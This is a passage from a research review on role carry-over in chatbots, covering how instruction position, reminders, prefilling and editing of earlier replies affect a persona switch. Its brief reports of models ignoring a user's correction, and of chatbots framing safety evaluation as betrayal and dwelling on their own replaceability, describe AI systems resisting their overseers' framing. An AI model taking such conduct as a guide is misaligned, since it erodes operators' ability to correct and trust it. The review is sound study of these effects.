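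Jiao and colleagues found signals for both rules in the models' early and middle layers, but a preference for one rule emerged only in the late layers. Switching off small groups of attention heads that reacted strongly to the conflicting example raised accuracy by up to 11% relative to its previous level, though by less than 2% for Qwen3-4B. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy. If characters work the same way, a model could represent both the pirate and the notary through its early and middle layers and still favor the wrong one in the late layers.

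But these tasks resemble a role switch only loosely. Nobody told the models which example to ignore, whereas line 10 explicitly ends the pirate role. The conflicting example was also in the minority, while the pirate's replies can outnumber the notary's samples. The rule in each task allowed only one right answer, but a reply can combine a notary's advice with a pirate's "Aye". And models have already learned in training how pirates talk, while they could learn the meaning of the question mark only from the examples.

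The study shows that an outnumbered example can still change a model's answer, so adding more notary samples may not cancel out the pirate's replies. To bring the experiment closer to a role switch, the researchers could add a sentence such as "From now on, the question mark means plus" and measure how much of the effect remains.

### Facts without a voice

Yu and colleagues' scores give little support to their claim that retrieval role-plays poorly because the retrieved passages are too coarse to convey tone and catchphrases. On a scale from 1 to 7 for speaking style, LLaMA-2's chat version scored 5.40 with prompting and 5.37 with retrieval, while Neeko, their trained system, scored only 4.96. The researchers attributed the chat model's high scores to its use of emojis and descriptions of actions, so the ratings may be a poor measure of how well it used catchphrases.

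The database determines how much of a persona's tone retrieval can supply. An encyclopedia entry on loan agreements wouldn't show how Hale talks, but a collection of his past conversations would. According to *COSER* (2025), a project on simulating established characters, models consistently benefit from retrieving a character's experiences and conversations.

Human ratings of ChatHaruhi, which retrieves scenes with dialogue, are mixed. Zhan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time-Matching*, ran it on Qwen3-32B and compared it with the same model without retrieval and with their own method. Twelve general participants and five linguistics experts rated how well the replies fitted six fictional characters, on a scale from 0 to 10:

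| Method | General participants | Linguistics experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without retrieval | 6.50 | 5.43 |
| ChatHaruhi | 6.13 | 5.80 |
| Test-Time-Matching | 7.26 | 6.43 |

The experts preferred ChatHaruhi to the plain model, while the general participants preferred the plain model. With so few raters and only one conversation per character for each method, neither difference is strong evidence.

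Test-Time-Matching handles facts and voice separately. The model first drafts a reply in a neutral style, based on the character's personality and background. Software then searches a database for facts to correct or expand the draft. Finally, the model rewrites the reply sentence by sentence, imitating similar lines the character has spoken. When the character has too few recorded lines, this rewriting can change the meaning.

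If an application used this method for Hale, the last stage could replace a leftover "Aye" with his own phrasing. It might not remove the pirate's view that a handshake is enough, because the model could pick up that view from the history while writing the draft. This too is an inference, because Zhan and colleagues didn't test a change of character partway through a conversation.

### Searches that return the old character

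ChatHaruhi searches with the current question only, so the pirate's earlier replies can't influence the results. But a short question often makes a poor search query. Zhan and colleagues had trouble finding relevant material that way, so they search with terms from the model's draft. If the draft for line 10 mentions boats and handshakes, the search may return passages about the pirate.

An application could also add recent messages to the query. Suppose its database contains line 1d, about loan agreements, and this passage about the pirate: "Barrow took back the boat after her brother broke their handshake, and left him on the quay." A simple search could rank the passages by how many words they share with the query, ignoring common words such as "the".

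| Search query | Words shared with the loan passage | Words shared with the pirate passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Should we put the loan in writing?" | 2 (loan, writing) | 0 |
| Lines 7 to 10 in full | 2 (loan, writing) | 4 (handshake, back, boat, quay) |

The pirate passage ranks first for the longer query, even though that query includes the instruction to become a notary. The application would then add new pirate material to the context after the user had asked the chatbot to switch personas.

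A shared database creates a similar risk even with a short query. To save computing and storage, Zhan and colleagues built one database for each book instead of one for each character, and they warn that this can lead a character to claim someone else's memories. A separate database for Hale would prevent this, but only if the software selects it after the switch. In ChatHaruhi's formula, *R* is a software setting, so if the user changes the role in an ordinary message and nothing updates *R*, the system will keep fetching the pirate's scenes on every turn.

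Irrelevant retrieved passages can do harm even in ordinary role-play. When a question goes beyond a character's knowledge, retrieval-based chatbots tend to overuse such passages or give uninformative answers, according to *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025). Wang and colleagues found that small models can do worse with retrieved dialogue. They scored answers to questions about a character by their overlap with reference answers. Adding retrieved exchanges to the character's description lowered their Chinese model's score from 34.1 to 25.3 but barely changed GPT-4's. They suspect that noisy search results distracted the smaller model.

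### A memory limited to one character

One way to keep out another character's material is to label each stored fact with the characters who could know it. In *Staying in Character* (June 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues did this in ReverieMem, a memory system for characters from novels. A character can know a fact because they took part in an event, witnessed it, or belong to an organisation where the fact is public, or because it is common knowledge in the story's world. When the model plays a character, the software searches only the facts with that character's label, along with first-person summaries of scenes the character was in.

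ReverieMem also varies a character's manner with the situation. For Sherlock Holmes, for example, it stores 50 patterns of speech and behaviour, ranging from shouting with excitement over a discovery to calm detachment. Each pattern includes an excerpt from the novel for the model to imitate. The model chooses a suitable pattern after an emotional event in the conversation and otherwise keeps the previous one.

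Tang and colleagues tested the system on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should have declined to answer the other 1,944. In *Dracula*, for instance, Dr Seward knows where his escaped patient went because he found him there, but he doesn't know what Lucy wrote in her private diary. The overall score is a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either kind of accuracy is low:

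score = (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁/*a*₁ + *n*₂/*a*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the system's accuracy on each. All the systems below used GPT-5 mini.

| System | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile, no retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Basic retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
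| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem, facts open to every character | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem, random labels | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

Basic retrieval helped characters answer questions but made them much worse at declining questions they should refuse. ReverieMem, which uses labels to limit the facts each character can access, did well on both. Opening its facts to every character lowered its overall score by about 21 points. But the benchmark uses the same kind of label to decide which questions a character should refuse. ReverieMem therefore had information closely tied to the correct answers that the other systems lacked, so its lead probably overstates its advantage.

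The evidence for the speech patterns is weaker. When the researchers removed them, GPT-4o's rating of emotional expression fell from 5.00 to 3.03 out of 5, while its rating of the character's knowledge barely changed. But removing the scene summaries or the facts lowered the emotional rating just as much, so these results don't show that a character's manner requires speech patterns as well as facts.

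The experiments did not test a change of character within a conversation. Each question went to a single character, and in the story-writing tests each character had its own memory. In the loan conversation, ReverieMem's labels could keep the pirate's material out of Hale's search results, and its excerpts could give Hale a distinct way of speaking. But neither would counteract the pirate's four replies if the application still included those replies in the context.

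Applying the labels strictly would also cause a new problem. The user told the pirate about the brother and the boat, and Hale wasn't there. If Hale may use only what he could know, he might reasonably answer line 10 with "Which loan do you mean?"

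## When does the new instruction win over the history?

In the existing tests, a new instruction works best when it is the latest one or when the software keeps it in the system prompt on every turn. It works less well when later messages contradict it, or when the software sends it once and then drops it. The content of the history also matters, and the best evidence for this comes from Paul, the agent that could answer as Claude after its persona dropped out of the system prompt.

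### How Paul lost the persona

Paul was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user on Discord, a messaging service. The software periodically sent it an automated message, called a heartbeat, prompting it to check for anything that needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and said it couldn't message the user on Discord.

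The agent lost its persona because of a software fault. The software added the persona to the system prompt when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the 21-message history remained intact. The remaining text was the prompt of the harness, the general-purpose program that ran the agent. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats displaced the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, even when a test replayed the original conversation word for word.

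This fault is a useful experiment because it changes the system prompt but not the history. In the loan conversation, the equivalent would be deleting the pirate's description from line 1 and keeping her four replies.

The main experiment had 60 sessions, each with 1 to 15 heartbeats followed by the greeting from the original incident. The software supplied the persona only on the first turn in 40 sessions and on every turn in the other 20. Fraile Navarro counted three kinds of failure: answering the greeting with the acknowledgement code for heartbeats, failing to recognise that the user was writing on Discord, and treating Paul as someone else.

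| Persona in the system prompt | Heartbeats | Sessions | Treated Paul as someone else | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| First turn only | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| First turn only | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

None of the 20 sessions with a constant persona failed, compared with 37 of the other 40. Every session had already failed after one heartbeat, so the failure rate could not rise with extra heartbeats. The lack of an increase is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that each heartbeat adds to the evidence for a different speaker. Extra heartbeats did change how the agents failed. Half of them answered the greeting with only the acknowledgement code after one heartbeat, but none did after 15, when more of them explained that the message was for Paul.

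Restoring the persona in time for the greeting prevented failure in all 10 sessions. In five other conversations, the agent first answered without the persona and treated Paul as someone else. Once the software restored the persona, the agent spoke as Paul again, although that reply was still in the history. A role description in the system prompt can therefore override at least one earlier reply that contradicts it.

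### When the history kept Paul going

In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation that brought out a lot of Paul's character, then left the persona out of the system prompt for the next message. None of the 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. When a single heartbeat replaced the conversation, 8 of 10 agents treated Paul as someone else, and all 10 failed in some way.

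This is the Paul result closest to role carry-over, because the earlier dialogue kept the model in a role that the system prompt no longer described. Similarly, if an operator deletes the pirate's description from line 1, the pirate's recent replies might keep the model in that role.

The comparison can't show whether the heartbeat displaced Paul or merely failed to sustain the role because, as Fraile Navarro acknowledges, it changed both the type of interaction and its content. A heartbeat comes from a machine and contains almost nothing about who is speaking. A human message unrelated to Paul, such as a request for a recipe, would help separate these explanations. If the agent also failed after that request, the lack of persona content would be the likelier cause.

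The follow-up may also overstate how well the role survived, because it counted only the agents that treated Paul as someone else. In another test, when the greeting did not address the agent as "Paul", none of 10 agents without the persona treated Paul as someone else, and they seemed to converse normally. Yet all 10 said they were Claude when asked directly about their identity. Some of the 20 agents that seemed to carry on as Paul might have said the same if asked.

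### Represented and enacted identity

A model can have a role in its context without speaking as that role. Fraile Navarro calls a role in the context a represented identity, and the role the model speaks as an enacted identity. The agents that said they were Claude still had messages about Paul in their history, so Paul was a represented identity, but their enacted identity was Claude.

The same gap appeared after users corrected the agent. In the original incident, the user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate," and the agent seemed to become Paul again. In the experiment, the same correction restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. One agent dismissed the correction as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

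Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had recovered, in this batch of sessions and a later one, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 of the agents that had kept the persona in the system prompt throughout.

Those figures come from a revised scoring scheme. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, but the coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and the underlying model. For instance, one agent called itself Paul with Opus 4.5 "under the hood", while another called itself Claude and described Paul as the bot's name. Under the revised scheme, coders judge which of the two is speaking, and three AI coders agreed on every reply. The difference is very large under both schemes, so the choice between them hardly affects the conclusion.

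This distinction gives a better definition of a clean role switch. After line 10, the chatbot should still represent the pirate, so that the notary can discuss the pirate's advice if the user asks, but it should no longer enact her. "The captain recommended a handshake, but I advise a written agreement" would be a clean switch, even though it refers to the pirate. A researcher could also ask the chatbot who is speaking, as long as the question names neither character. In Paul's case, the name in the greeting changed how the agent responded.

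The experiments tested only one model in one harness, and only a return to the default assistant. The agents that stopped speaking as Paul reverted to Claude, an identity the model already had from training. The model was not trained to be Edmund Hale, so a switch to him might need a stronger instruction.

### A rule in the latest message

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation missing from the Paul experiments, in which a message explicitly tells the agent to change. It used formatting rules, which a program can check. *IHEval* is a benchmark for the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the conversation history and tool output.

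In one task, a system message set a formatting rule that the model had to follow while answering a question. The researchers varied the turn between the rule and the question. Either the whole turn followed the rule, only the model's reply broke it, or both the user's instruction and the model's reply conflicted with it. The scores below are percentages, and the last column averages six models.

| Position of the rule | Earlier turn | Latest user message | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Average |
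|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message as the question | None | Contains the rule | 86.5 | 83.9 | 85.9 |
| System message | None | No conflict | 86.7 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| System message | Follows the rule | No conflict | 86.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| System message | Reply breaks the rule | No conflict | 78.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
| System message | Instruction and reply conflict | No conflict | 73.2 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
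| System message | Instruction and reply conflict | Also conflicts | 28.6 | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| Latest user message | Conflicts with the rule | Contains the rule | 86.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

One earlier reply that broke the rule lowered the average score from 79.6 to 68.9, although no user had asked for the violation. We'd expect this if the model treats its earlier replies as examples. Adding a conflicting user instruction lowered the score further, to 59.5.

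When the rule came in the latest message, a conflicting earlier turn had almost no effect. The average was 84.2, compared with 85.9 for the same rule with no history. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because developers usually train models to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes a request mid-conversation.

The two results suggest that how the role is switched matters. If the operator replaces line 1, the pirate's replies come after the notary's description, as in the rows where the system message had less influence. If the user assigns the notary role in line 10, the new instruction comes last, as in the bottom row. The user's instruction might work better even though a system message has more authority.

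But a formatting rule is much simpler than a character, because a reply either meets it or doesn't. A reply can take on a new character only partly, for example by sounding mostly like a notary but keeping an "Aye" from the old role. Models sometimes blend conflicting instructions. In another *IHEval* task, the system message asked for the verbs in a passage and the user asked for a Spanish translation, and Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

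The wording of an instruction also mattered. In a separate analysis with a conflicting first turn, stating the system message's rule more strictly raised the average score from 41.0 to 55.4. A general statement that system messages outrank everything else brought no noticeable improvement. "Answer only as Edmund Hale, with none of the captain's expressions" might therefore work better than a reminder about whose instructions take priority. All the models in the benchmark date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may handle these conflicts differently.

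### Position, role and label

An instruction in a system prompt normally comes earlier than one in a user message, has a different chat role, and may be labelled in its wording as the operator's policy. The October 2026 study *Position, Role or Label?* separates these three differences by sending the same text in different ways. It covers 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with 1,080 scenarios and almost 1.9 million replies. In a typical scenario, two instructions specify different capitalisation styles for the field names in a data file.

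When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether its reasoning mode was on. These figures leave out replies that followed neither instruction. When the instructions were in separate messages, models followed the first one only 23% to 63% of the time, and they followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 combinations of model and mode.

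The same pattern held inside the system message, where the second of two conflicting lines won only 11% to 36% of the time. If an operator switched roles by adding the notary's description beneath the pirate's in line 1, the pirate's would come first, which was the stronger position in these tests. A separate message after the pirate's replies would probably be a better place for the notary's description. However, the second line in these tests didn't say that it replaced the first, so a phrase such as "from now on" might make a difference.

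The position of the user's request also mattered. Qwen 3 followed the later of two instructions 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the request. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an instruction after the request as a correction to it.

The system role alone did little to protect an operator's instruction from later ones on the Qwen models. An operator's instruction at the start won 6% to 17% of its conflicts with a later line on Qwen 3 and 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5. It won 63% and 76% on the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank operators above users. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's text less often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The system message also contained the tool definitions, so the system role may not be the cause.

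When a developer message, which has higher privilege than a user message, came last, the gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of conflicts. When the same labelled text came last in a user message, one model followed it in 54% of conflicts and the other in 63%. Moving the system message to the end raised the share of conflicts in which Qwen 3 followed it by 20 to 48 percentage points, but that share exceeded half in only 3 of 10 combinations of model and mode.

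A system prompt may override a history that merely shows another character, but still lose to a later message containing a request for one. This could explain the apparent conflict between these results and the Paul experiments, in which the system prompt determined which identity the agent adopted. Paul's history contained no instruction to become someone else, whereas the Qwen tests included a later line with an explicit request for something different.

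In the loan conversation, the operator assigned the pirate persona in line 1. If the user had asked for the pirate in line 2 instead, changing the system prompt would leave that request in the history, after the notary's description. The notary instruction would then conflict with the user's request as well as the pirate's replies.

A user might not learn that the chatbot had followed the history instead of the new instruction. A search for typical phrases found that at most 2.9% of replies flagged the conflict or hedged about it.

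### Long conversations that weaken a role

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their chatbots' characters faded over conversations of more than 100 rounds, especially when the user set practical tasks. This suggests that not every reply in a role makes that role harder to leave. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history to the whole conversation, and asked the same test questions after each part so they could compare answers to one question after histories of different lengths.

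The practical tasks included a shortbread recipe and a plan for four days in Lyon. The other dialogues were interviews with questions such as "Where did you grow up?" An AI judge scored each reply for the character's knowledge, style and consistency, and all three scores fell in both kinds of dialogue. In a sample of 50 replies, the judge's scores were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale 94% of the time.

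The researchers also searched for words that distinguished a character's answers from the same model's answers without a persona. For Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, one such word was "Magnificent". After the full dialogues, they found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than with no history. The characters' answers to a personality questionnaire also moved away from the expected scores and closer to the model's default.

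Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description, so the model's trained habits take over. Their result also means that old replies don't always accumulate as evidence for a role. If a chatbot playing Gaston gives a recipe with one boast, that reply is a weak example of Gaston and may be a good example of the default assistant. A hundred such replies could then make the character easier to replace.

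The topic of the dialogue doesn't explain everything, though. Answers to questions about the character's own background and expertise got worse after both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them. Gaston, for example, became less convincing when asked about himself, even after a long interview on that subject.

In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, how to hurt someone. With no history, it answered in character. After 102 interview rounds, it refused as a safety-trained assistant would. Larger models drifted less from their characters overall, but the decline was still significant in the largest ones tested.

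None of these dialogues included a role switch, but they suggest that the number of replies the chatbot has given as the pirate is a poor guide to how hard she will be to replace. She may be much more noticeable after four vivid replies about the sea than after a hundred rounds of practical advice, when little of her may remain. The notary's role could fade in the same way after the switch.

### Correcting an established account

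In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a message partway through a conversation could stop a model from continuing a story it had been telling about itself. They asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to answer as psychotherapy clients. The models often described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety evaluation as betrayal.

The researchers ran 100 sessions, divided equally among four conditions. After five questions, they did one of the following:

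- continued without interruption
- inserted a neutral summary of the conversation
- told the model to answer each remaining question afresh and not to treat its earlier descriptions as memories
- gave a corrected summary and told the model to treat it as authoritative

The correction described the client's operation as technical, without shame or fear, and denied that the client saw evaluation as punishment. The earlier conversation stayed in the context in every condition. Coders who did not know which condition each answer came from then checked it for 11 themes, including shame, replaceability and pressure from evaluation.

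The correction did not reduce the themes. Over the whole session, corrected conversations scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than uninterrupted ones, with a 95% interval from 0.27 lower to 0.85 higher. Those totals include the first five answers, which came before the correction, but comparing the answers just before and just after it also showed no reduction.

The instruction to answer afresh worked better. The average number of themes per answer fell by 0.67 after it, largely because of Gemini. The totals for whole sessions still weren't clearly lower than in uninterrupted conversations.

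Another experiment by Khadangi and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the failed correction was carry-over. They asked the same questions in continuous conversations and in separate chats, one per question. The total number of themes differed little between the two. The first answers already contained 2.33 themes on average, before there was any history to influence them. The models and the questions were therefore enough to produce most of the story.

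History had some effect. The number of themes rose slightly from question to question in continuous conversations but fell slightly across the new chats. Earlier replies may have strengthened the account without being its main source.

The correction may also have been less effective because it mentioned shame, punishment and replacement in order to deny them, which could have prompted the model to discuss them again. The researchers propose a correction that avoids those concepts. A role-switch instruction such as "Stop playing the pirate" has a similar problem because it contains the word "pirate".

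More importantly, the correction left the model in the role of the client. The equivalent in the loan conversation would be "Captain Barrow has no strong feelings about paperwork," which changes the character's views without replacing her. Line 10 explicitly ends her part and starts another, so it might work when correcting her views would not.

Requests about a specific answer had a clearer effect. In another set of sessions, Khadangi and colleagues asked models to restate each answer in a more balanced way. The restatements contained over 25% fewer themes than the original answers, even though those answers were still in the conversation. If the chatbot slips and says "Aye", a user might similarly do better to ask for the same answer in Hale's formal style than to repeat that the chatbot is no longer playing the pirate.

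### Which differences between the tests matter?

The table compares the instruction that competed with the history in each case. "Throughout" means the software included the instruction in the context for every reply.

| Test | Privilege | Position | How often | History | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's persona restored | System prompt | Start | Restored after one turn without it | Agent treats Paul as someone else | Paul returns in 5 of 5 |
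| Harness prompt without Paul | System prompt | Start | After the first turn | Rich conversation with Paul | 0 of 20 treat Paul as someone else |
| Harness prompt without Paul | System prompt | Start | After the first turn | Heartbeats | 37 of 40 fail |
| Formatting rule in *IHEval* | System message | Start | Throughout | Conflicting instruction and reply | 59.5%, down from 79.6% |
| Formatting rule in *IHEval* | User message | Latest message | Once | Conflicting earlier turn | 84.2%, compared with 85.9% |
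| Opposite personality | System-level prompt | After one round | Once | Old instruction and one round of dialogue | Works, but often more weakly |
| Fictional characters | System message | Start | Throughout | More than 100 rounds | Character fades |
| Correction in therapy | User message | After five answers | Once | Recurring themes | No detectable reduction |

A late position helped the formatting rule, but it didn't guarantee that a new personality would take full effect. Jia and colleagues gave the new personality both advantages by adding it as a system-level prompt after the old dialogue. The results may differ because a formatting rule specifies exactly what to change, while a personality leaves the model much more to infer. The experiments also used different models and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A new role is probably more like a personality than a formatting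 rule.

An instruction can also stop working while it is still in the context. Paul's persona was reliable when it appeared on every turn, but the fictional characters faded even though their descriptions stayed in the system message. Paul's conversations were much shorter. The instructions that disappeared from Paul's system prompt were also much longer, at about 17,000 characters of text, including guidance on heartbeats and Discord, while each fictional character's description was about a paragraph.

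The two studies also measured different things. Fraile Navarro checked whether the agent knew it was Paul and could respond to its user. Luz de Araujo and colleagues rated how fully each reply expressed a character's knowledge and manner. An agent that gave its name as Paul but otherwise wrote like any other assistant could pass Fraile Navarro's check and still score poorly on these ratings.

In these comparisons, the effect of repeating the persona description is hard to separate from the effect of having it in the context at all. When the software restored Paul's persona, it put the description back into a system prompt that had lost it, rather than adding a second copy to a context that already had one. Leins and colleagues test repeating a description that is already in the context as a remedy for drift.

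None of the tests in the table covers a leading model from late 2026, and newer models may follow a role change more reliably. Better instruction-following would not necessarily fix the Paul failures, because the software had stopped sending the persona on those turns and the model had no current instruction to be Paul.

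## Does editing or dropping the history give a clean switch?

If software deletes the pirate's replies before the notary answers, they can't influence his answer, but he also can't use any information in them. Software can instead keep the replies and add a reminder, or keep some of their content in another form. No study seems to have compared these methods when a chatbot changes roles, so the evidence comes from experiments on persona drift, ordinary chats and changes of subject.

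The table shows six remedies applied to the loan conversation, starting with the one that leaves the most old text. The second column counts the words marked in bold in the original transcript. In every row except the first, the operator has also replaced the pirate's description in line 1 with Edmund Hale's.

| Remedy | Pirate words left | What the notary loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the new role | 55 | Nothing |
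| Old replies labelled as the pirate's | 42 | Nothing |
| Old replies removed, user messages kept | 1 ("Captain") | All the pirate's advice, such as checking the hull |
| Neutral summary of the conversation | 0 | Exact wording and any detail the summary omits |
| Separate history for each character | 0 | Everything the user told the pirate, unless software copies it |
| New conversation | 0 | Everything, unless the user repeats it |

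### Reminders

A reminder puts the role description, or a note about it, near the end of the context. In 2023, a developer tried this with a chatbot that played Charles Darwin on one of OpenAI's models. Putting the system message just before the user's latest message made no difference. When the developer put it after the latest message, the chatbot kept the role. Told to act like Einstein, it replied that it couldn't switch between historical figures in one conversation, though it broke character in that reply by calling itself an AI language model. In further tests, it sometimes offered to leave the role.

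This is one person's account of a few chats, but it shows a risk of reminders, which is that a repeated instruction reinforces whichever role it describes. If the software kept adding the pirate's description after line 10, every turn would include text that works against the user's request for a notary.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in their study of drift. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, a model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, for a maximum total score of 54.

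The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

- the full persona description, repeated word for word
- two fixed sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt
- a new instruction from a separate model, naming behaviours that the student was showing too little or too much

For the first two kinds, some conversations had reminders after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software sent a reminder only when the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The third kind always used this adaptive timing. Each reminder stayed in the context for one reply.

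| Reminder | Timing | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Two fixed sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect. Without reminders, the score then fell by 2.39 points from one rating to the next. With behaviour-specific instructions it fell by 0.32, so the reduction is

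(2.39 − 0.32) / 2.39 ≈ 87%.

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Adaptive timing had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. The benefit of a reminder seems to have been brief. In the conversations with fixed schedules, the score barely changed across intervals with a reminder but fell by about five points across intervals without one. The intervals without a reminder include the early decline before the first one, so the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated.

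The 87% figure may also overstate how well the behaviour-specific instructions work, because the model that wrote them received ratings of each symptom from the same judges whose later ratings determined the result. The other reminders contained no information about what had gone wrong. The experiment also can't show whether the ratings, the fresh wording or the fit with the latest messages made the difference.

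For a role switch, this suggests a correction should name the behaviour to change. If the notary says "Aye" and praises handshakes, "Begin with a plain yes or no, and recommend written documents" may work better than "Remember that you are Edmund Hale." But software can write such a correction only after a bad reply, and the first reply after line 10 has no earlier notary replies to support it. A reminder that describes the notary can be added before that reply.

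In the ADHD experiment, the reminders did not have to overcome an old character. The student's earlier replies were at least partly in the right role, but all four of the pirate's replies are in the wrong one, so a reminder might help the notary less than it helped the student. A reminder should help more when the role description is missing altogether, as it was for Paul.

In May, Anthropic (2026) introduced mid-conversation system messages, which operators can use to send Claude temporary reminders. According to Anthropic, an operator can limit a reminder to a single turn so that old copies don't pile up in the model's input. The reminder goes after the user's message, where the Darwin developer's instruction also worked.

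### Prefilled replies

A developer can also write the first words of a reply and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. Anthropic's older guide *Keep Claude in character* recommended this for long role-plays. Its example was a career coach whose replies began with "[Joe from AI Career Coach Co.]".

In the loan conversation, the developer could begin the next reply with "[Edmund Hale, notary] Yes." The pirate tends to open with words such as "Aye" and "Bah", so this would replace the word most likely to show carry-over. The rest of the reply would also follow a label with the notary's name. But the guide gives no measurements, and a correct first word wouldn't stop the model from recommending a handshake in the next sentence.

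Prefilling, which means ending a request with a partly written reply, no longer works on many Claude models. The Claude 4.6 models return an error. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), prefilling can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Developers who run an open model can still prefill, because they control all the text the model continues.

### Old replies under another name

Some applications divide their work among several agents, each with its own instructions, and pass the conversation between them. This creates the same problem as a role switch. The standard chat format labels every model reply the same way, so the second agent receives the first agent's replies as if they were its own.

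*Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) describes how Google's Agent Development Kit handles old replies when one agent takes over from another. The software can turn them into background information, with a tag such as "[For context]" and the name of the agent that wrote them. Lin warns that without this change, the new agent will "hallucinate that it performed those actions".

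For the notary, line 7 might become: "For context, Captain Barrow said: 'Bah! Paper be for landlubbers. A handshake binds kin.'" He can then discuss her advice as someone else's opinion. On the Bayesian account, the line is still evidence of how Barrow talks, but much weaker evidence of how the next speaker will talk. The label also moves her words out of the positions where the model's own replies normally appear.

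Lin reports no test of how well this works. All 42 words are still in the context, so a model could pick up an "Aye" from the quotation. Li and colleagues' drift experiments showed something similar: a chatbot can pick up another speaker's instructions from that speaker's messages. Relabelling is probably most useful when the user wants the notary to comment on what the pirate said.

### Do the old replies help?

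Removing a chatbot's earlier replies would be a poor remedy if the chatbot needed them to answer well. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots do in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM. The conversations covered coding, maths, science, business, education and creative writing.

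Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 wrote new answers to the users' messages from the second round onward. They answered with the full history and with four shorter versions. The first version replaced each old reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]" and included a system message explaining why. The second replaced each old reply with a one-sentence summary written by the model being tested. Both versions kept all the user's messages. The third kept only the latest exchange, and the fourth kept only the new message.

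GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one based on the full history, judging quality and whether the answer stayed on topic. Its quality verdict matched a researcher's in 74 of 80 sampled comparisons.

| What the model received | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
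| User messages and placeholders | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| New message only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Results count as "comparable" if they were better than those with the full history, statistically indistinguishable from them, or slightly worse, with a gap of no more than 10 percentage points between the two confidence intervals. The summaries often did better than the full history, and they also made the median answer about 25% shorter.

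The old replies in this main test came from the original chats, so other models had written most or all of them. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model's own answers went back into the history. In that version, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with the placeholders than with their full replies, while Qwen and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full history. The benefit of keeping old replies therefore depended on the model and on who had written the replies.

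The judge may have favoured the full history because it had read the old replies. When the researchers showed the judge only the user's messages, the placeholder version often did about as well as the full history.

### Which questions need them?

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the users' later messages into three types. The last column applies each type to the loan conversation.

| Type of message | Share | Example from the study | Example for the notary |
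|---|---|---|---|
| New request | 36.4% | "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film" | What does a notary do? |
| Follow-up with specific feedback | 30.5% | "Use Python instead of Java for the code example" | Explain the risks of a loan without a contract, but more briefly. |
| Follow-up without specific feedback | 33.1% | "Reflect on your response" | Was that good advice? |

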